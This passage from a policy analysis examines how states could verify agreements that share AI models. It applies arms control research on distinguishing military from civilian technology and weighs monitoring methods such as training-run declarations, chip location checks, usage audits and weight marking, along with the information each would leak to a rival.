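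In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, the amount of inspection an agreement needs depends on distinguishability, meaning how different the military and civilian versions of a technology look. A warship looks different from a freighter, so satellites and spies can check a limit on warships. If the two versions look the same, inspectors have to go inside facilities. What they would see there depends on integration, meaning how widely a country uses the technology across its economy and armed forces. Inspectors checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones might also learn how well the country could make other military drones in a war and how its companies built their best batteries.

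Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time and count as more than one case, so there are 29 cases in total.

| Telling military from civilian use | How widely used | Cases | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Narrowly | 2, including long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreements with little need for inspection |
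| Hard | Narrowly | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Easy | Widely | 16, including warships and aircraft | Many agreements, checked by spying or limited inspections |
| Hard | Widely | 5, including cyber weapons and drones | Almost no agreements |

Some arms control researchers use the term "dead zone" for technology that is both hard to classify as military or civilian by sight and widespread in the economy. The only agreement covering such technology, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing system of verification. Nuclear technology is also hard to classify by sight, but it is a small part of most economies, so states that admitted inspectors to their reactors revealed little else about their armed forces.

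The history of rockets shows that a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. The Soviets launched satellites and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centers. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

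A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but they could find no way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless without revealing too much, and several rounds of talks failed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, but their study doesn't test this. They left AI out of their 24 technologies because they excluded those that only improve other weapons, such as electricity. In an appendix they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, but warn that counting such cases would overstate the theory's success, since states had little to gain from limiting them. The dead zone contains only five cases, and the same two researchers judged the technologies and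 why talks failed.

Unlike most arms control, a sharing agreement also gives the recipient something valuable in return for admitting inspectors, much as countries got imported reactors in return for accepting safeguards. The recipient might therefore tolerate more exposure than a state that was only giving up a weapon. But a rival with good models of its own would gain less from the deal and have more to hide, so it would be less willing to admit inspectors, even though it is the kind of recipient the giver most needs to inspect.

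### Telling a military model from a civilian one

Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology's military uses are from its civilian ones by four criteria: its physical properties, how a country develops it, how a country deploys it, and how quickly it can be converted from civilian to military use. Hickey applied the general idea of distinguishability to frontier models in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which he wrote while working at OpenAI. His statement that every company producing frontier models was American is out of date, but most of his reasoning still holds.

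A model's physical properties tell inspectors very little. Its weights fit on an external hard drive, and nothing about the drive shows who will use them. Hickey rates algorithms as the least distinguishable part of AI and computing power as somewhat more distinguishable, because a large data center is visible. But the chips inside it have so many civilian uses that owning them proves little about military use.

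An inspector could learn more from how a country develops a model, but only late in the process. The first and longest stage of training uses a vast mixture of general text for civilian and military models alike. Hickey argues that the smaller, specialized data used for fine-tuning would be more revealing. A collection of satellite images with every missile launcher labeled, for example, would be hard to explain as civilian work. But an army would keep that collection on a closed network, and fine-tuning leaves few outward signs because it needs few chips.

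How easily outsiders can detect a deployed model depends on its use. A model that guides a drone or a missile is part of hardware that satellites can photograph and spies can examine, and Hickey rates such hardware as highly distinguishable. A model that summarizes intercepted messages runs on an office server, and outsiders know of such uses mainly from the PLA's own tenders.

A narrow system's purpose is also clear, unlike a general system's. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defense system that could stop shorter-range missiles but would have done little against Russia's. In 2009 Vladimir Putin was content for the United States to deploy it near the Black Sea because it was plainly meant to defend against Iran. A general model gives no such reassurance, since the same weights might help against either country.

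Speed matters because a slow conversion gives other states time to notice. A navy that turned merchant ships into warships would need months in a shipyard. A military can use a shared model for translation without converting it, and the short deadlines in PLA tenders would leave outsiders only a few months to notice a narrow adaptation. A new weapon usually takes years of testing. In 2024, Hickey thought civilian progress fed only weakly into military capability because models weren't reliable enough. Since then, American forces have used Claude during operations, and AISI has watched models take over simulated networks, so his estimate is probably too low for intelligence and cyber work.

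By these marks together, AI-guided weapons fall closer to warships, while intelligence, planning and cyber operations fall squarely in the dead zone. A shared model is easiest to convert to those last three uses.

### What monitoring could detect

Large training runs are the easiest activity to monitor because they need thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months of work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Companies would keep records that would reveal any tampering, and a joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask to visit a site if the figures didn't match.

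Such a system could detect training but not its purpose. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. The system would also miss most adaptation of existing models. For example, the PLA laboratory that wanted 16 chips would account for 0.08 percent of the computing at a site with 20,000. But if a giver had shared training know-how, watching for large training runs might be the only way to learn that the recipient was using that know-how to build new models.

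Monitors could also track the machines that make the most advanced chips, as Hickey suggests. When he wrote, only the Dutch company ASML produced these machines, and it sold them to a small number of buyers. Tracking them would help monitors estimate how many chips a country might have, but not how it uses them.

Chip location checks would show roughly where a chip is. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Shanghai receives the reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,200 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 600 kilometers. That would show that a chip sold to a Shanghai hospital hadn't moved to Beijing, which is over 1,000 kilometers away. It couldn't show whether the chip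 was in the hospital or in a nearby barracks.

Location checks are better at detecting smuggling between countries than diversion within one, because a soldier can use a chip in a civilian data center over a network without anyone moving it. The checks would also cover only chips that have the location-checking feature, and a recipient with a copy of the weights could also run the model on Chinese chips.

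Only an audit of what the model does could detect military use directly. Daley mentions hardware that could use cryptography to confirm how it had been used without revealing the details. For a shared model, a chip might sign a record of each session. Software that both governments had examined might then search the records and report only whether it had found a violation, so the government that shared the model wouldn't see patients' files or company secrets.

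If one request in 10,000 were military, a human auditor who read 5,000 requests at random would have a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one. Reading 50,000 would raise the chance to 99 percent, and software could scan every request. Recognizing a military request is harder than coming across one, since a question about a ship's engine manual might concern a ferry or a frigate.

An audit also covers only the chips enrolled in it. If a recipient had a million suitable chips and audits covered 95 percent of them, the remaining 50,000 could run more than 3,000 separate jobs the size of the one the PLA laboratory had in mind. To prove that no military unit had a copy of the weights, inspectors would need access to military networks, which no rival is likely to grant.

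| Method | Training | Location | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's records of hosted access | Sometimes reveal distillation | Don't reliably show where the user is | Show requests and answers, but not what happens to the answers |
| Monitoring of computing sites | Detects large runs | Shows where large sites are | Doesn't distinguish civilian from military |
| Chip location checks | Don't detect it | Show it roughly, for chips with the feature | Don't detect it |
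| Private audits | Could detect it on covered chips | Don't show it | Could detect some military use on covered chips |

Developers can also mark weights so that experts can recognize a copy or trace a modified version to its source. If a PLA system carried such a mark, the giver would have good evidence of diversion. Tse and colleagues caution that these marks aren't fully reliable. Someone would also first have to get hold of the system, more likely through a defector or a captured drone than through an inspection.

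Hickey proposes that states examine each other's models, much as members of the Open Skies Treaty photographed each other's territory. They would run agreed tests and share the results, starting among allies. Such tests could show that a model can plan a cyberattack, which would help a government judge how dangerous a rival's models are. But they couldn't show whether anyone had used the model that way, and a general model would probably pass the same tests whether a hospital or an army used it.

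### What inspectors would learn besides

Better monitoring doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier to reach. Records that show a country is obeying a training limit could also show how quickly it can mobilize its chips, which sites do military work and how often its best lab runs experiments. Daley describes a cycle that could develop, in which fear of spying leads a state to release less information, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and more access increases the fear of spying. AI makes the problem worse because a future model could extract secrets from records that seem harmless today.

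His main remedy is to design monitoring that verifies compliance while revealing as little else as possible. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks of extra information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a state's intelligence service.

Governments would also have to agree on how much doubt to tolerate. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspection. Opponents of sharing AI could likewise point, usually correctly, to some use of a model that any given monitoring system would miss.

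Detection can also come too late. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. The same is true of an audit that finds a military copy of shared weights.

A giver could instead set conditions on things that are easier to observe. Hickey thinks limits on weapons are more workable than limits on the models inside them, and Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to manage behavior instead of capabilities. For example, a giver might continue hosted access only while the recipient refrained from attacking the giver's hospital networks, or kept certain autonomous weapons away from a disputed border. The giver would need no inspectors in the recipient's data centers, although attackers can disguise who they are. But it could respond to an attack only after it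 had happened, and such conditions would not limit quiet uses such as intelligence analysis.
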